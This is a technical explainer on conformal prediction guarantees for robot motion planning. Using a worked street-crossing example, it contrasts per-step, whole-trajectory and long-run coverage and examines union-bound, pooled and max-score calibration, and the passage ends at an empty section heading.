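# Per-Step, Whole-Trajectory and Long-Run Coverage in Conformal Safety Guarantees

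## What conformal prediction promises and what a safe episode requires

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for putting error bounds on a predictor. It uses the predictor's errors on recorded data to compute a region around each new prediction. The region contains the true value with a probability the user picks in advance, such as 95%. The method works with any predictor, including neural networks, and needs no model of how the data arise. In robotics, the predictor often forecasts where pedestrians or vehicles will be a moment from now. The planner keeps the robot away from the regions around these forecasts, and the designers claim on that basis that the robot is safe.

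A reviewer who reads that the predictor is "95% covered" will want to know how likely the robot is to finish a run without a collision. That depends on which event happens 95% of the time and on how the planner uses the prediction regions.

One example is a robot that crosses a street. Each complete crossing is an episode of T = 60 time steps, each half a second long, and the sequence of positions during the crossing is its trajectory. The engineers have K = 1,000 recorded crossings that they did not use for training, and they want the probability of failure in a crossing to be at most δ = 0.05. The episode length and failure probability follow an experiment in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) with a simulated car at an intersection with four pedestrians.

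### From recorded errors to a region

Planners mostly use split conformal prediction, which uses separate data for training and for measuring errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) traces the method to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. For a single time step, say step 30, the method works as follows.

1. Train the predictor on one set of recordings and then leave it unchanged.
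2. Run it on each of the K recordings in the calibration set, which played no part in the training. Give each recording a nonconformity score, a number that grows with the error of the prediction. Here the score is the distance between the pedestrian's position at step 30 and the position that the predictor gave for her one step earlier.
3. Sort the K scores from smallest to largest.
4. Take the ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up, and call it C. In a new crossing, the region at step 30 is the disc of radius C around the predicted position.

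The calibration recordings have to be separate from the training data because a predictor usually fits its training data better than new data, so errors on the training set would give too small a radius. When a recording contains several pedestrians, Lindemann and colleagues suggest scoring it by the largest individual error, so that the same radius can be used for every pedestrian.

Suppose for a moment that the engineers have only 20 calibration crossings, with these (invented) errors at step 30, in metres:

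0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16, 0.17, 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.24, 0.26, 0.29, 0.32, 0.37, 0.46

For δ = 0.05, the rule gives 21 × 0.95 = 19.95, which rounds up to 20, so the radius is the largest score, 0.46 m. For δ = 0.10, it gives 21 × 0.90 = 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the radius is the second largest score, 0.37 m.

The 19th score, 0.37 m, is at least as large as 19 of the 20 errors, or 95% of them. But a radius of 0.37 m would contain the next pedestrian with probability 19/21, or about 90.5%, because the new crossing takes a place in the ranking too. The "+ 1" corrects for this. Some papers leave it out. For example, Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, use the plain 95% quantile and accept coverage slightly below the target. The loss is about a tenth of a percentage point with 1,000 recordings, but about 4.5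 points with 20.

For δ = 0.04 the rule asks for the 21st of 20 scores. By convention the radius is then infinite, which is valid and useless. A finite radius needs ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ ≤ K. Since K is a whole number, the rounding makes no difference, and the condition becomes

(K + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ K, that is, 1 − δ ≤ Kδ, that is, K ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

For δ = 0.05, this is 19 recordings. The lowest failure probability that K recordings allow is 1/(K + 1), so with 1,000 crossings the engineers can go no lower than about 0.001 at a single step.

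### Why the region contains the truth

The proof's only assumption about the data is that the K calibration crossings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Dependent draws can be too, such as draws without replacement from a finite archive, or crossings that all take place on one day with randomly chosen weather. A thousand crossings on dry days followed by one in the rain are not exchangeable, because the rainy crossing always comes last.

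Write p for ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, so that C is the p-th smallest calibration score, and suppose first that no two scores are equal. Now put the new crossing's score in line with the K calibration scores. If it lands in one of the first p places, at most p − 1 calibration scores lie below it. The p-th smallest calibration score then lies above it, and the region contains the pedestrian. If it lands in place p + 1 or later, at least p calibration scores lie below it, so it exceeds C and the pedestrian is outside the region. The region therefore contains her exactly when the new score takes one of the first p of the K + 1 places. By exchangeability every place is equally likely, so

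P(new score ≤ C) = p/(K + 1) ≥ 1 − δ.

Ties can only raise this probability. Without ties, the value is exact for every sample size, a result that *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (Marques, 2023) also derives. For the 1,000 crossings, p is 951, so the coverage is 951/1,001, or 95.005%. Rounding up adds at most 1/(K + 1) to the coverage, so the method overshoots its target only slightly.

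The proof does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. A poor predictor has large errors on the calibration set and so gets a large radius, which leaves the robot less room to move but does not change the coverage. The probability is an average over both the draw of the calibration set and the new crossing, as *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) states explicitly. This matters later, in judging what a particular set of 1,000 recordings guarantees.

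Exchangeability also determines what counts as one data point. Errors at neighbouring steps of the same crossing tend to be similar. If the predictor is wrong about a pedestrian at step 30, it will probably be wrong at step 31. Each crossing therefore counts as one data point, and K is 1,000 rather than 60,000, the number of recorded steps. *ENCP* (2026), a method for robots that navigate by spoken or written instructions, likewise assumes that episodes are exchangeable but allows steps within an episode to depend on one another in any way.

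Researchers sometimes relax the rule. In *Safe-Ballbot*, Vu and Nguyen (2026) calibrate a planner for a robot that balances on a ball, using 4,000 sets of errors taken from 20 instants in each of 200 simulated obstacle trajectories. They acknowledge that these are only approximately exchangeable with a new prediction, and they check the result on fresh trajectories, where coverage at individual steps was between 0.893 and 0.910 against a target of 0.90. This is reassuring for that simulator, but it replaces the proof with a measurement that researchers would have to repeat for obstacles that move differently.

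### Where "for all t" stands

The region described so far is for a single step, but a crossing has 60 steps, each with its own region. Let R_t be the prediction error at step t and C_t the radius of the region at that step, and call step t a miss if R_t > C_t. A designer who claims coverage for these 60 regions could mean at least three different things.

The safety claim is different because it concerns violations. Let x_t be the robot's position at step t and Y_t the pedestrian's. Let c(x, y) be a function that is at least zero when the situation is acceptable, such as the distance between x and y minus 0.5 m. A violation is a step at which c(x_t, Y_t) is below zero. Lindemann and colleagues pose the planning problem in these terms, and the last row of the table gives their requirement.

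| | In symbols | For the street crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Per-step marginal coverage | for all t: P(R_t ≤ C_t) ≥ 1 − δ | Name one step in advance. In at least 95% of crossings there is no miss at that step. |
| Trajectory-level coverage | P(R_t ≤ C_t for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | In at least 95% of crossings there is no miss at any of the 60 steps. |
| Long-run average coverage | (number of misses in N steps)/N → δ as N → ∞ | Over an endless sequence of steps, the share with a miss settles at 5%. |
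| Episode claim | P(c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ 0 for all t) ≥ 1 − δ | In at least 95% of crossings the robot keeps its distance at every step. |

The top two rows contain the same symbols in a different order. In per-step coverage, "for all t" is outside the probability sign, so there are 60 separate statements, each about a single step. Trajectory-level coverage and the episode claim both have it inside, so each is one statement about the whole crossing.

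Long-run coverage concerns the share of steps covered in the limit and gives no probability for an episode. Gibbs and Candès prove it for a rule that keeps adjusting the regions as misses occur. Their result is attractive because the proof makes no assumption about the data, but it leaves open where in the sequence the misses fall.

In 1,000 crossings of 60 steps each, a 5% miss rate produces 3,000 misses. These could be 60 misses in each of 50 crossings, with none in the other 950. They could also be three misses in every crossing, spread evenly over the steps. Both patterns fit a per-step guarantee of 95% and a long-run miss rate of 5%, but only the first fits a trajectory-level guarantee of 95%. So if the reviewer's "95% covered" is a per-step figure, it does not determine how many crossings are free of misses. Finding that number requires further assumptions or a different calibration.

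Trajectory-level coverage implies per-step coverage, since a crossing with no misses has no miss at step 30, but the converse does not hold. *ENCP* defines both trajectory coverage and average coverage over steps, and proves that the average is at least as high as trajectory coverage. The share of covered steps in an episode is 1 when every step is covered and is never negative otherwise, so its average is at least the probability that every step is covered.

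The distinction is easy to overlook in print. Yang, Lee and Han (2025) state both forms one after the other in *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments*. Their per-step lemma ends with "≥ 1 − δ̄, ∀h", with the quantifier outside the probability bracket, while their joint lemma has an intersection over all h inside it. Vu and Nguyen write in their abstract that their radii "bound the prediction error with a prescribed probability", which could be read either way, but they add in the body of the paper that the guarantee holds "only per horizon step".

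A probability guarantee can also cover other quantities. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proves that, with high probability, the share of steps with a miss in a new trajectory stays below a bound. This guarantee applies to a single episode, not just to a long-run average. But a 5% share of 60 steps is still three misses, and one may be enough to cause a collision.

The range of t also matters. Planners look only a few seconds ahead, so "for all steps" may mean all steps of one plan. The planner of Yang and colleagues predicts 30 steps ahead, and their joint lemma covers those 30. In their simulations, the robot replanned at every step and took an average of 167 to 175 steps to reach its goal, depending on the computing time available. A run therefore contains well over a hundred plans, and the lemma applies to each one separately.

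Lindemann and colleagues deal with this by changing which regions the guarantee covers. Their robot carries out only the first step of each plan before it plans again, so the regions that matter for the executed path are those one step ahead at each of the T planning instants. Their theorem covers all T regions jointly.

### From coverage to safety

Lipschitz continuity of the function c connects coverage, which is about predictions, to safety, which is about distances. Suppose c changes by at most L metres for each metre that the pedestrian's position changes. Then c is Lipschitz continuous in her position, with constant L. For the distance minus 0.5 m, L is 1, because moving the pedestrian by a metre cannot change her distance from the robot by more than a metre.

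Now let the planner obey a stricter constraint than the one that matters. With Ŷ_t for the predicted position, it has to keep

c(x_t, Ŷ_t) ≥ L·C_t

rather than merely c(x_t, Ŷ_t) ≥ 0. Engineers call this tightening the constraint. If there is no miss at step t, the true position lies within C_t of the predicted one, and therefore

c(x_t, Y_t) ≥ c(x_t, Ŷ_t) − L·R_t ≥ L·C_t − L·C_t = 0.

With the 0.46 m radius from the small example, the robot stays at least 0.96 m from the predicted position. The pedestrian is at most 0.46 m from that position, so she and the robot are at least 0.5 m apart.

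The argument is general. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, apply it to a robot that must come within 0.6 units of each of two places, whose locations it knows only through noisy sensors. The planner makes the robot come within 0.6 − C of each sensor reading. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) does the same for errors in the model of the robot's motion, and shows that any plan that solves the tightened problem for the model also solves the original problem for the real system.

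Every crossing without a miss is thus a crossing without a violation, so the probability of a safe crossing is at least the probability of a crossing without a miss. But the inequality above applies to one step at a time. It turns a statement about predictions into one about distances without moving "for all t" into or out of the probability. Trajectory-level coverage over the 60 steps therefore gives the episode claim, while per-step coverage gives per-step safety. Vu and Nguyen, who use the same triangle inequality, obtain a clearance that holds with 90% probability at each step of the plan taken alone. Long-run coverage gives long-run safety, as in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026). Tightening at the individual steps cannot turn a per-step or long-run guarantee into one about an episode.

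All this assumes that the planner obeyed the tightened constraint. Sometimes it cannot, for instance when a pedestrian turns suddenly and no allowed motion keeps the required distance. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem assumes that a solution exists at every planning instant, but in their simulated intersection they had to permit small breaches of the constraint because their simple car model did not match the simulator. Vu and Nguyen permit breaches but penalize them heavily in the planner's objective, and they report how often breaches occur.

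During a breach, a violation can happen without a miss. The probability of a violation is therefore at most the probability of a miss plus the probability of a breach, and conformal prediction bounds only the first. Motion between time steps also needs its own margin.

When the planner does respect the regions, a violation can happen only if there is a miss, and a miss need not cause one. Suppose a pedestrian is predicted to be five metres from the robot, but she stops to look at her phone and ends up 0.7 m from the predicted position. This is a miss because the error exceeds the 0.46 m radius, but she is still more than four metres from the robot. A violation requires the robot to be close and the error to be large and in the robot's direction, all at the same step. In most traffic this will be much rarer than a miss. The guaranteed 95% is therefore a lower bound, and the actual share of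 safe crossings may be well above it. In the simulated intersection, Lindemann and colleagues counted one run with a violation among 100, whereas their target of δ = 0.05 allows five on average.

A good collision record is poor evidence of coverage, because a planner whose regions miss in most episodes can still go a long time without a collision if the misses happen far from the robot. Vu and Nguyen report that their regions removed all collisions in 30 random crossings but only reduced them in an endless run among three roaming obstacles. Thirty crossings is also a small sample. If each carried an independent 5% risk of collision, all 30 would still be collision-free about one time in five.

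Harmless misses make the tightened constraint too conservative, because the robot leaves room for errors that could not have hurt anybody. One remedy is to calibrate the clearance itself. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) computes, at planning time, a lower bound on the clearance the vehicle will have, and corrects this bound using clearances from recorded drives. Prediction errors that leave the clearance unchanged then don't enlarge the correction. Planning windows from the same drive depend on each other, so the method treats each drive as a single calibration point, scored by its worst window.

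## Calibrating each time step separately

The simplest way to extend the single-step method to a whole crossing is to repeat it for each of the 60 time steps. The engineers run the predictor on all 1,000 recorded crossings and write its one-step-ahead errors into a table with a row for each crossing and a column for each time step. They sort each column separately and take the 951st smallest entry as the radius for that step. This gives 60 radii, C_1 to C_60, which are larger at steps where pedestrians often change direction.

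Each column holds one error per crossing, so the proof for a single step applies to it unchanged, no matter how the columns depend on each other. *Safe Merging in Mixed Traffic with Confidence* (2024), which gives an automated vehicle a separate conformal predictor for each time step of a merge, relies on the same fact. The engineers get per-step marginal coverage.

### What per-step coverage implies for a crossing

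To keep the arithmetic clean, treat the radii as fixed numbers, and suppose that the error at each step exceeds its radius with probability exactly δ. Write M_t for a miss at step t. Then

max P(M_t) ≤ P(M_1 or M_2 or … or M_T) ≤ P(M_1) + P(M_2) + … + P(M_T).

The left inequality holds because a miss at a particular step is also a miss somewhere in the crossing. The right one is the union bound, or Boole's inequality: adding the probabilities counts a crossing with several misses several times, so the sum can only be too large. With P(M_t) = δ at every step, this becomes

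max(0, 1 − Tδ) ≤ P(no miss in the episode) ≤ 1 − δ.

For 60 steps and δ = 0.05, the per-step miss probabilities sum to 3, so the lower bound is zero and the share of crossings without a miss can be anything from 0 to 0.95.

Both ends of the range are possible. For the upper end, suppose one pedestrian in 20 is reading her phone, and the predictor is wrong about her at every step and right about everyone else. The same 5% of crossings then have a miss at each step, so the other 95% have no misses at all.

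For the lower end, suppose that every pedestrian breaks her stride once every ten seconds, or 20 steps, and that the predictor never predicts it. The first break is equally likely to fall on any of the first 20 steps, so the probability of a miss at any given step is again 1 in 20. Yet every crossing contains exactly three misses, so whole-trajectory coverage is zero. In an episode of only 10 steps, the same pedestrian would cause a miss half the time, which is the most that the coverage bound of 1 − 10 × 0.05 allows.

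If misses at different steps were independent, the probability of a crossing without one would be (1 − δ)^T = 0.95^60, or about 0.046. Real prediction errors are seldom independent, and a simple model shows how much this matters. Let misses come in runs with an average length of r steps, and let a new run be equally likely to start after any step without a miss. For misses to take up a share δ of all steps, that chance has to be δ/(r(1 − δ)), and so

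P(no miss in the episode) = (1 − δ) × (1 − δ/(r(1 − δ)))^(T − 1).

| How misses depend on each other | Probability of a crossing without a miss |
|---|---|
| Spread so that every crossing has three | 0 |
| Independent | 0.046 |
| Runs of 5 steps on average (2.5 seconds) | 0.51 |
| Runs of 20 steps on average (10 seconds) | 0.81 |
| All in the same 5% of crossings | 0.95 |

Per-step coverage is 95% in every row, and the average number of misses per crossing is three.

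The same sum applies to guarantees that cover a few steps at a time. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a guarantee for a driving controller over the next n steps, then cuts a longer drive into blocks of n steps and adds up their failure probabilities, so the bound grows linearly with time. If such a guarantee covered 10 steps with failure probability 0.05, a 60-step crossing would have six blocks and a bound of 0.30.

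### Calibrating at δ/T

The union bound also shows how to get a guarantee for the whole episode. If each step is allowed a miss probability of only δ/T, these probabilities sum to δ over T steps, so the episode has no misses with probability at least 1 − δ. This is called the Bonferroni correction, and it was used in forecasting before it was used in robotics. The survey *Conformal Methods for Quantifying Uncertainty in Spatiotemporal Data* (2022) describes a forecasting method called CF-RNN, which treats each future step as a separate prediction task and applies this correction.

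For the street crossing, each step now gets 0.05/60, or 1/1,200. A finite radius at failure probability δ needs (1 − δ)/δ recordings, and putting δ/T in place of δ gives

K ≥ T/δ − 1.

That is 1,199 crossings. With 1,000, each radius would have to be the 1,001st smallest of 1,000 errors, which doesn't exist, so all 60 radii are infinite. The number of crossings required grows in proportion to the length of the episode and to 1/δ. At δ = 0.01, it would be 5,999. The engineers could get finite radii from their 1,000 recordings for a 50-step crossing at δ = 0.05, or for the full 60 steps at δ = 0.06.

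With 1,199 crossings, exactly enough to meet the requirement, the radius at each step is the largest error recorded for that step, so a single tracking fault in the recordings can determine the radius.

How much wider the regions become depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose the radius for 95% coverage is 0.40 m. If the errors in the two directions are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, the radius at level 1/1,200 is 1.54 times as large, or 0.62 m. If the size of the error has an exponential distribution, the factor is 2.4 and the radius is 0.95 m. If the probability of an error larger than r falls off as 1/r², the factor is the square root of 60 and the radius is 3.1 m. With the 0.5 m clearance added, the robot would have to stay 3.6 m away from every predicted position and might never find a gap on a busy street. This last case matters because pedestrians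 who usually walk straight on but occasionally turn back produce errors with a long tail.

The union bound wastes little when misses at different steps are independent. In that case, 60 steps at 1/1,200 each give a 4.9% chance of at least one miss, close to the 5% allowed. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (Calafiore, 2026) gives a sharper rule for independent errors, which multiplies the coverage probabilities instead of adding the failure probabilities. For the street crossing, this would lower the data requirement only from 1,199 to 1,170. The bound is wasteful when misses overlap. If all the misses fall in the same crossings, the true failure probability is 1 in 1,200, and the robot keeps a distance suited to 99.9% when the engineers asked for 95%. A single score for the whole crossing, such as the weighted maximum in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series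 using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), avoids this waste.

### The first use in planning

Lindemann and colleagues brought the correction into robot planning, in the paper on dynamic environments that they first posted in 2022. Their theorem has two parts. With every radius calibrated at δ/T, each of these statements holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

- All the regions predicted at time zero, for steps 1 to T, contain the true positions.
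- All the one-step-ahead regions, each predicted one step before it is needed, contain the true positions.

The first part was already known from CF-RNN, though not for networks that feed their own predictions back in as inputs. It supports a robot that makes one plan at the start and carries it out without taking new observations. The second part was new and supports a robot that replans at every step. The difference matters because a forecast made at time zero gets worse the further ahead it reaches, so its regions grow.

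Their first experiment used ORCA, a crowd simulator, with three pedestrians and episodes of 20 steps of an eighth of a second. They trained a neural network on 2,000 trajectories, calibrated on another 2,000 and tested on 500. With δ = 0.05, each step is allowed a failure probability of 0.0025, which requires at least 399 calibration trajectories. With 2,000, the radius at each step was the fifth largest calibration error. The pedestrians stayed inside all the regions predicted at time zero in 498 of the 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, against a target of 95%.

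The two failures show that the misses overlapped almost completely. If misses at the 20 steps had been independent, about 24 of the 500 trajectories would have contained one, compared with about one trajectory if the misses had always occurred together. This overlap is expected when forecasts are made at time zero, because a pedestrian who leaves the predicted path tends to stay off it. The union bound therefore counted what was nearly a single event 20 times. Replanning recovered some of the lost efficiency, reducing the average cost of the robot's path, which included a penalty on speed, from 414 to 367.1.

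The street crossing is modelled on the second experiment, which used the driving simulator CARLA, with 1,000 trajectories for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. The car planned twice a second for 30 seconds, looking ten steps ahead because a single plan for all 60 steps was infeasible. In this experiment, Lindemann and colleagues departed from their theorem in three ways.

They calibrated at δ/30 although the run had 60 steps, explaining that recordings were scarce because CARLA produces data only in real time. Allowing a miss probability of 0.05/30 at each of 60 steps gives a total of 0.10, so the theorem supports a 90% claim for the full run. The exact ranks give a slightly better bound. With 1,500 recordings, δ/30 selects the second largest error, which a new error exceeds with probability 2/1,501, so the bound over 60 steps is 0.080. But they had enough recordings to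 calibrate at δ/60, which needs only 1,199 by their own formula. That would have selected the largest error at each step and lowered the bound for the whole run to 60/1,501, or 0.040.

They also replaced the separate radii for a given number of steps ahead with the smallest of them, because these radii were similar throughout the run. This lowers coverage at every step except the one that supplied the radius, and the theorem does not limit how far coverage can drop. Using the largest radius would have kept the guarantee.

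A rough calculation shows that the loss need not be small. If errors had the same distribution at all 60 steps and were independent between steps, a new error would typically have a probability of 0.004 of exceeding the smallest of the 60 second-largest errors, one from each step. That is about three times the calibrated value, and the chance of a miss during the run would be around 0.23. In CARLA, errors at neighbouring steps surely depend on each other, so the radii would vary less and the loss would be smaller.

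The third change was to add slack variables, which permit small breaches of the constraint. The paper does not report how many steps used them.

None of this did visible harm in the tests, which had one violation in 100 runs. A result that good would occur about 0.03% of the time if the true violation rate were 10%, and about 4% of the time if it were 5%. The one-step regions held in 99.985% of cases, compared with the 99.83% guaranteed by calibration at δ/30. If that figure covers the 6,000 steps of the test runs, there was about one miss, compared with the eight expected at the calibrated level. Clustering is a likely reason, since misses concentrated in a few bad runs can easily be absent from a sample of 100. Lindemann and colleagues write that the single failure confirms their theorem, but the theorem does not quite describe the planner they tested, so the result is better read as a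 favourable test of that planner.

### Giving some steps more of the budget

The union bound requires the failure probabilities α_t allotted to each step t to add up to δ, but they need not be equal. A large radius does not hinder the robot while it waits on the kerb but hinders it greatly while it passes between two pedestrians, so the engineers would like to allot small shares of δ to the waiting steps and large shares to the passing steps. Control engineers call this risk allocation. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) lets the planner optimise the shares along with the motion. Calafiore states the corresponding rule for conformal regions and points out that it is only a union bound, but is useful because it can combine time steps, outputs and separate safety requirements into one guarantee.

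With conformal regions, the shares come in whole units. If the engineers have 5,999 crossings, the smallest share that gives a finite radius is 1/6,000, and the budget of 0.05 contains 300 such units. Equal allocation gives each of the 60 steps five units, and the radius at each step is then the fifth largest error at that step. Alternatively, the engineers can give one unit to each of the 50 less critical steps, where the radius is then the largest error, and 25 units to each of the 10 steps in the middle of the road, where it is the 25th largest. Both allocations guarantee 95% coverage for the whole crossing.

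Unequal shares cannot reduce the amount of data needed. Every step needs a share of at least 1/(K + 1), so with 1,000 crossings the 60 steps need at least 60/1,001 ≈ 0.0599 in total. The engineers could leave a step out of the budget only if the robot's position at that step were safe wherever the pedestrians might be. They must also fix the shares before looking at the calibration errors, or choose them using separate recordings. If they try many allocations and keep the one with the most convenient radii, the calibration errors are no longer exchangeable with the error on a new crossing.

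*Conformal Prediction in The Loop* (Wang and Ning, 2025) revises the shares while the robot is moving. Its reasoning is that each share is an allowance set before anyone knows where the robot will be, and most steps do not use all of it. The method divides the recordings into two sets.

1. The first set supplies the radii, as before, from shares α_t that add up to δ.
2. When the robot has reached its position for step t, the method takes the prediction errors at step t from the L recordings in the second set and adds each of them to the current prediction. It counts how many of the resulting obstacle positions would violate the safety constraint. The risk charged to that step is β_t = (1 + count)/(1 + L).
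3. The method subtracts the charges so far from δ and divides the remainder among the steps still to come. It can do this equally, or it can repeatedly move risk from steps where the robot has room to spare to steps where the radius restricts the path.

In 1,000 simulations of a quadrotor with δ = 0.05, equal redistribution lowered the average trajectory cost by 11.34% compared with the fixed shares of Lindemann and colleagues. Moving risk to the restrictive steps lowered it by 58.50%. An example with a simulated vehicle shows how reallocating risk can lower the cost. With more risk assigned to step 9, the planner found a path between two obstacles that it otherwise had to go around. The robot avoided collisions in 98.8% of runs with fixed shares and in 96.3% with the most flexible method, which used more of the allowed risk without exceeding it.

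The method needs a lot of data. Even a step at which the robot is far from everyone counts for 1/(L + 1) toward the total allowed failure probability. In the street crossing, this is less than the original share of 1/1,200 only if L is above 1,199, and the first set needs another 1,199 recordings for its radii. The engineers would therefore need about 2,400 crossings before the feedback began to help.

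In their proof, Wang and Ning treat β_t as an upper bound on the collision probability at step t, but their formula for its expected value shows only that β_t is high enough on average. If the true probability is 0.002 and L is 1,000, the second set contains no collision in about 13.5% of draws, and β_t is then about half the true value. The more flexible version also chooses the shares using the same errors that set the radii, whereas the coverage statement for each step assumes a share fixed beforehand. In the quadrotor simulations, collision avoidance met the target at all four values of δ, from 0.05 to 0.20. This is good evidence for the simulated quadrotor, but proving the 95% would take a further argument.

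### Pooling the steps of a crossing

Pooling all the errors into one sorted list would give engineers who are short of recordings a finite radius even at a level of 1/1,200, since a thousand crossings contain 60,000 errors. But these errors are not exchangeable with the next one, because they are grouped by crossing. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (Lee, Barber and Willett, 2023) names repeated measurements within groups as a typical case in which ordinary exchangeability fails. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) gives the example of a medical database with several observations on each patient, where a patient corresponds to a crossing here.

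A pooled radius guarantees coverage only on average across time steps, so the misses can be concentrated in a few of them. Suppose a predictor is accurate at 57 of 60 steps but poor at the three when a pedestrian leaves the kerb, which is when misses matter most. Those three steps are 5% of the total, so the pedestrian can be outside a pooled 95% radius at all three in every crossing while pooled coverage is still 95%.

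Pooling also overstates the sample size. In an extreme case, the error stays constant within each of 21 crossings. The pooled list has 1,260 entries, 60 from each crossing, and for δ = 0.05 the rule selects the 63rd largest. The 60 largest entries all come from the worst crossing, so the radius is the error of the second worst, and a new crossing exceeds it with probability 2/22, or 9.1%. If the rule were applied to one error per crossing, it would select the largest of the 21 errors, and the probability would be 1/22, or 4.5%.

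The ranking argument limits this damage. At most KTδ of the pooled errors exceed the radius, and the new crossing can add at most T more. Since the crossings are exchangeable, the new one has on average no more than an equal share of that total. Its expected fraction of steps with a miss is therefore at most (Kδ + 1)/(K + 1), which exceeds δ by (1 − δ)/(K + 1). The excess can be 4.3 percentage points with 21 crossings but is less than 0.1 points with 1,000. This helps explain why Vu and Nguyen, who pooled errors from the same trajectories, still measured coverage close to their target.

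An excess of 0.1 percentage points is large when the target miss probability is very small. From 60,000 pooled errors, engineers could compute a finite radius for a miss probability of 1 in 10,000 per step. If the errors were constant within each crossing, that radius would equal the worst crossing's error, and the true miss probability would be 1 in 1,001, about ten times the claimed probability.

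Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas compare pooling with subsampling, which draws observations from the groups, and recommend repeated subsampling to anyone who wants a coverage guarantee. Another option is to reduce each trajectory to one number. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) does this for a monitor on a two-armed robot. It notes that time steps are correlated and calibrates on the largest score in each trajectory.

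Sometimes there are no separate trajectories, only one long log. Practitioners have often calibrated on such logs and found the coverage close to what they asked for, even though consecutive errors are far from exchangeable. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, explain why. They consider n past points and ask for the probability that the region for the next point contains it. For a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, and a predictor trained on other data that uses no past observations, they prove that coverage is at least

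1 − δ − min over τ of [τ/(n + 1) + 2β(τ)].

Here the mixing coefficient β(τ) measures how dependent two stretches of the series are when τ points separate them. It is unrelated to Wang and Ning's β_t. If dependence fades quickly, a small τ makes both terms small. A predictor that uses the last L observations adds roughly L/n to the loss. Barber and Pananjady construct series for which the loss is at least (1 − δ)/4 times this amount, so the bound cannot improve by more than a constant factor. In their simulations with moving averages, the loss appeared to grow in proportion to the length of the dependence divided by n. An earlier bound by Oliveira and colleagues was on the order of the square root of that ratio.

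For a log of 60,000 errors in which dependence vanishes after 60 steps, the loss in coverage is at most 60/60,001, or about 0.1 percentage points. The earlier bound would be on the order of 3 points. So a per-step claim of 95% coverage from a long log is nearly right if the series is stationary.

The result concerns only one future point, however, so the range from 0 to 0.95 still applies to a whole crossing. The union bound does not help much either. The allowance per step is δ/T = 0.00083, which is smaller than the possible loss of 0.001, and the two together add up to 0.11 over 60 steps instead of 0.05. To support a claim about a whole episode this way, engineers need a log much longer than τT/δ, which is 72,000 steps here, or ten hours.

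When the errors come from separate crossings, counting crossings gives a better argument for a pooled radius. Suppose the engineers pool the 60,000 errors and calibrate at 1/1,200. The radius is then the 50th largest error, so at most 49 errors exceed it. Those errors come from at most 49 crossings, so at least 951 of the 1,000 recorded crossings stay within the radius at every step. Ranking the crossings by their largest error shows that a new crossing will do the same with probability at least 951/1,001, just over 95%. The radius is finite and valid for the whole crossing, even though the engineers chose it by wrongly assuming 60,000 independent points. Calibrating on each crossing's largest error from the start gives a radius that is never larger and often smaller.

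## Calibrating whole trajectories with one score

A crossing contains a miss exactly when its worst error is too large for the regions. To get a guarantee for the whole crossing, engineers can therefore reduce each recording to its worst error and calibrate using that one number. An error of half a metre may be ordinary at one step and alarming at another, so the usual score multiplies the error at each step by a positive weight before taking the largest.

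1. Choose weights w_1 to w_60 without looking at the 1,000 calibration crossings.
2. Run the predictor on each calibration crossing, compute the error R_t = ‖Y_t − Ŷ_t‖ at every step, and give the crossing the score S = max(w_1R_1, …, w_60R_60).
3. Sort the 1,000 scores and take the 951st smallest as C.
4. In a new crossing, use a disc of radius C/w_t around the predicted position at step t.

If all weights equal 1, C is the 951st smallest of the 1,000 worst errors, and the robot uses that radius at every step.

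### Why the regions cover the whole crossing

The largest of several numbers is at most C exactly when each of them is at most C. Therefore

S ≤ C ⇔ w_tR_t ≤ C for all t ⇔ R_t ≤ C/w_t for all t.

The same formula turns every crossing into its score, so if the crossings are exchangeable, the scores are too. The ranking argument for a single step then applies to the scores unchanged, and

P(R_t ≤ C/w_t for all t) = P(S ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

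This is trajectory-level coverage, and it overshoots the target as little as the single-step method does.

The proof assumes nothing about how the errors within a crossing depend on each other, because each crossing contributes only one score to the ranking. The dependence affects only the size of C. The pedestrian reading her phone causes a large score only for her own crossing, but if every pedestrian breaks stride, every crossing has a large score, and C is then large enough to contain most of these breaks.

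A finite C requires only 19 crossings, the same number as for a single step, whereas the union bound requires 1,199. This minimum does not depend on the length of the episode, but C tends to be larger for longer episodes because they offer more chances for a large error. The guarantee covers only the recorded steps, so scores from 60-step crossings do not extend it to step 61. *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (2026) studies joint regions whose horizon can grow with the sample size.

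With suitable weights, the score can match or improve on any other set of radii. Suppose radii r_1 to r_60, found by any method, cover the whole crossing with probability at least 1 − δ. If w_t = 1/r_t, every crossing that stays within these radii has a score of at most 1, so the score is at most 1 with probability at least 1 − δ. With plenty of recordings, C is then at most about 1, so the new radii C·r_t are at most about as large as the old ones. If the union bound gives smaller radii in an experiment with the same target, the likely causes are poorly chosen weights or too few recordings.

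### How much smaller the regions become

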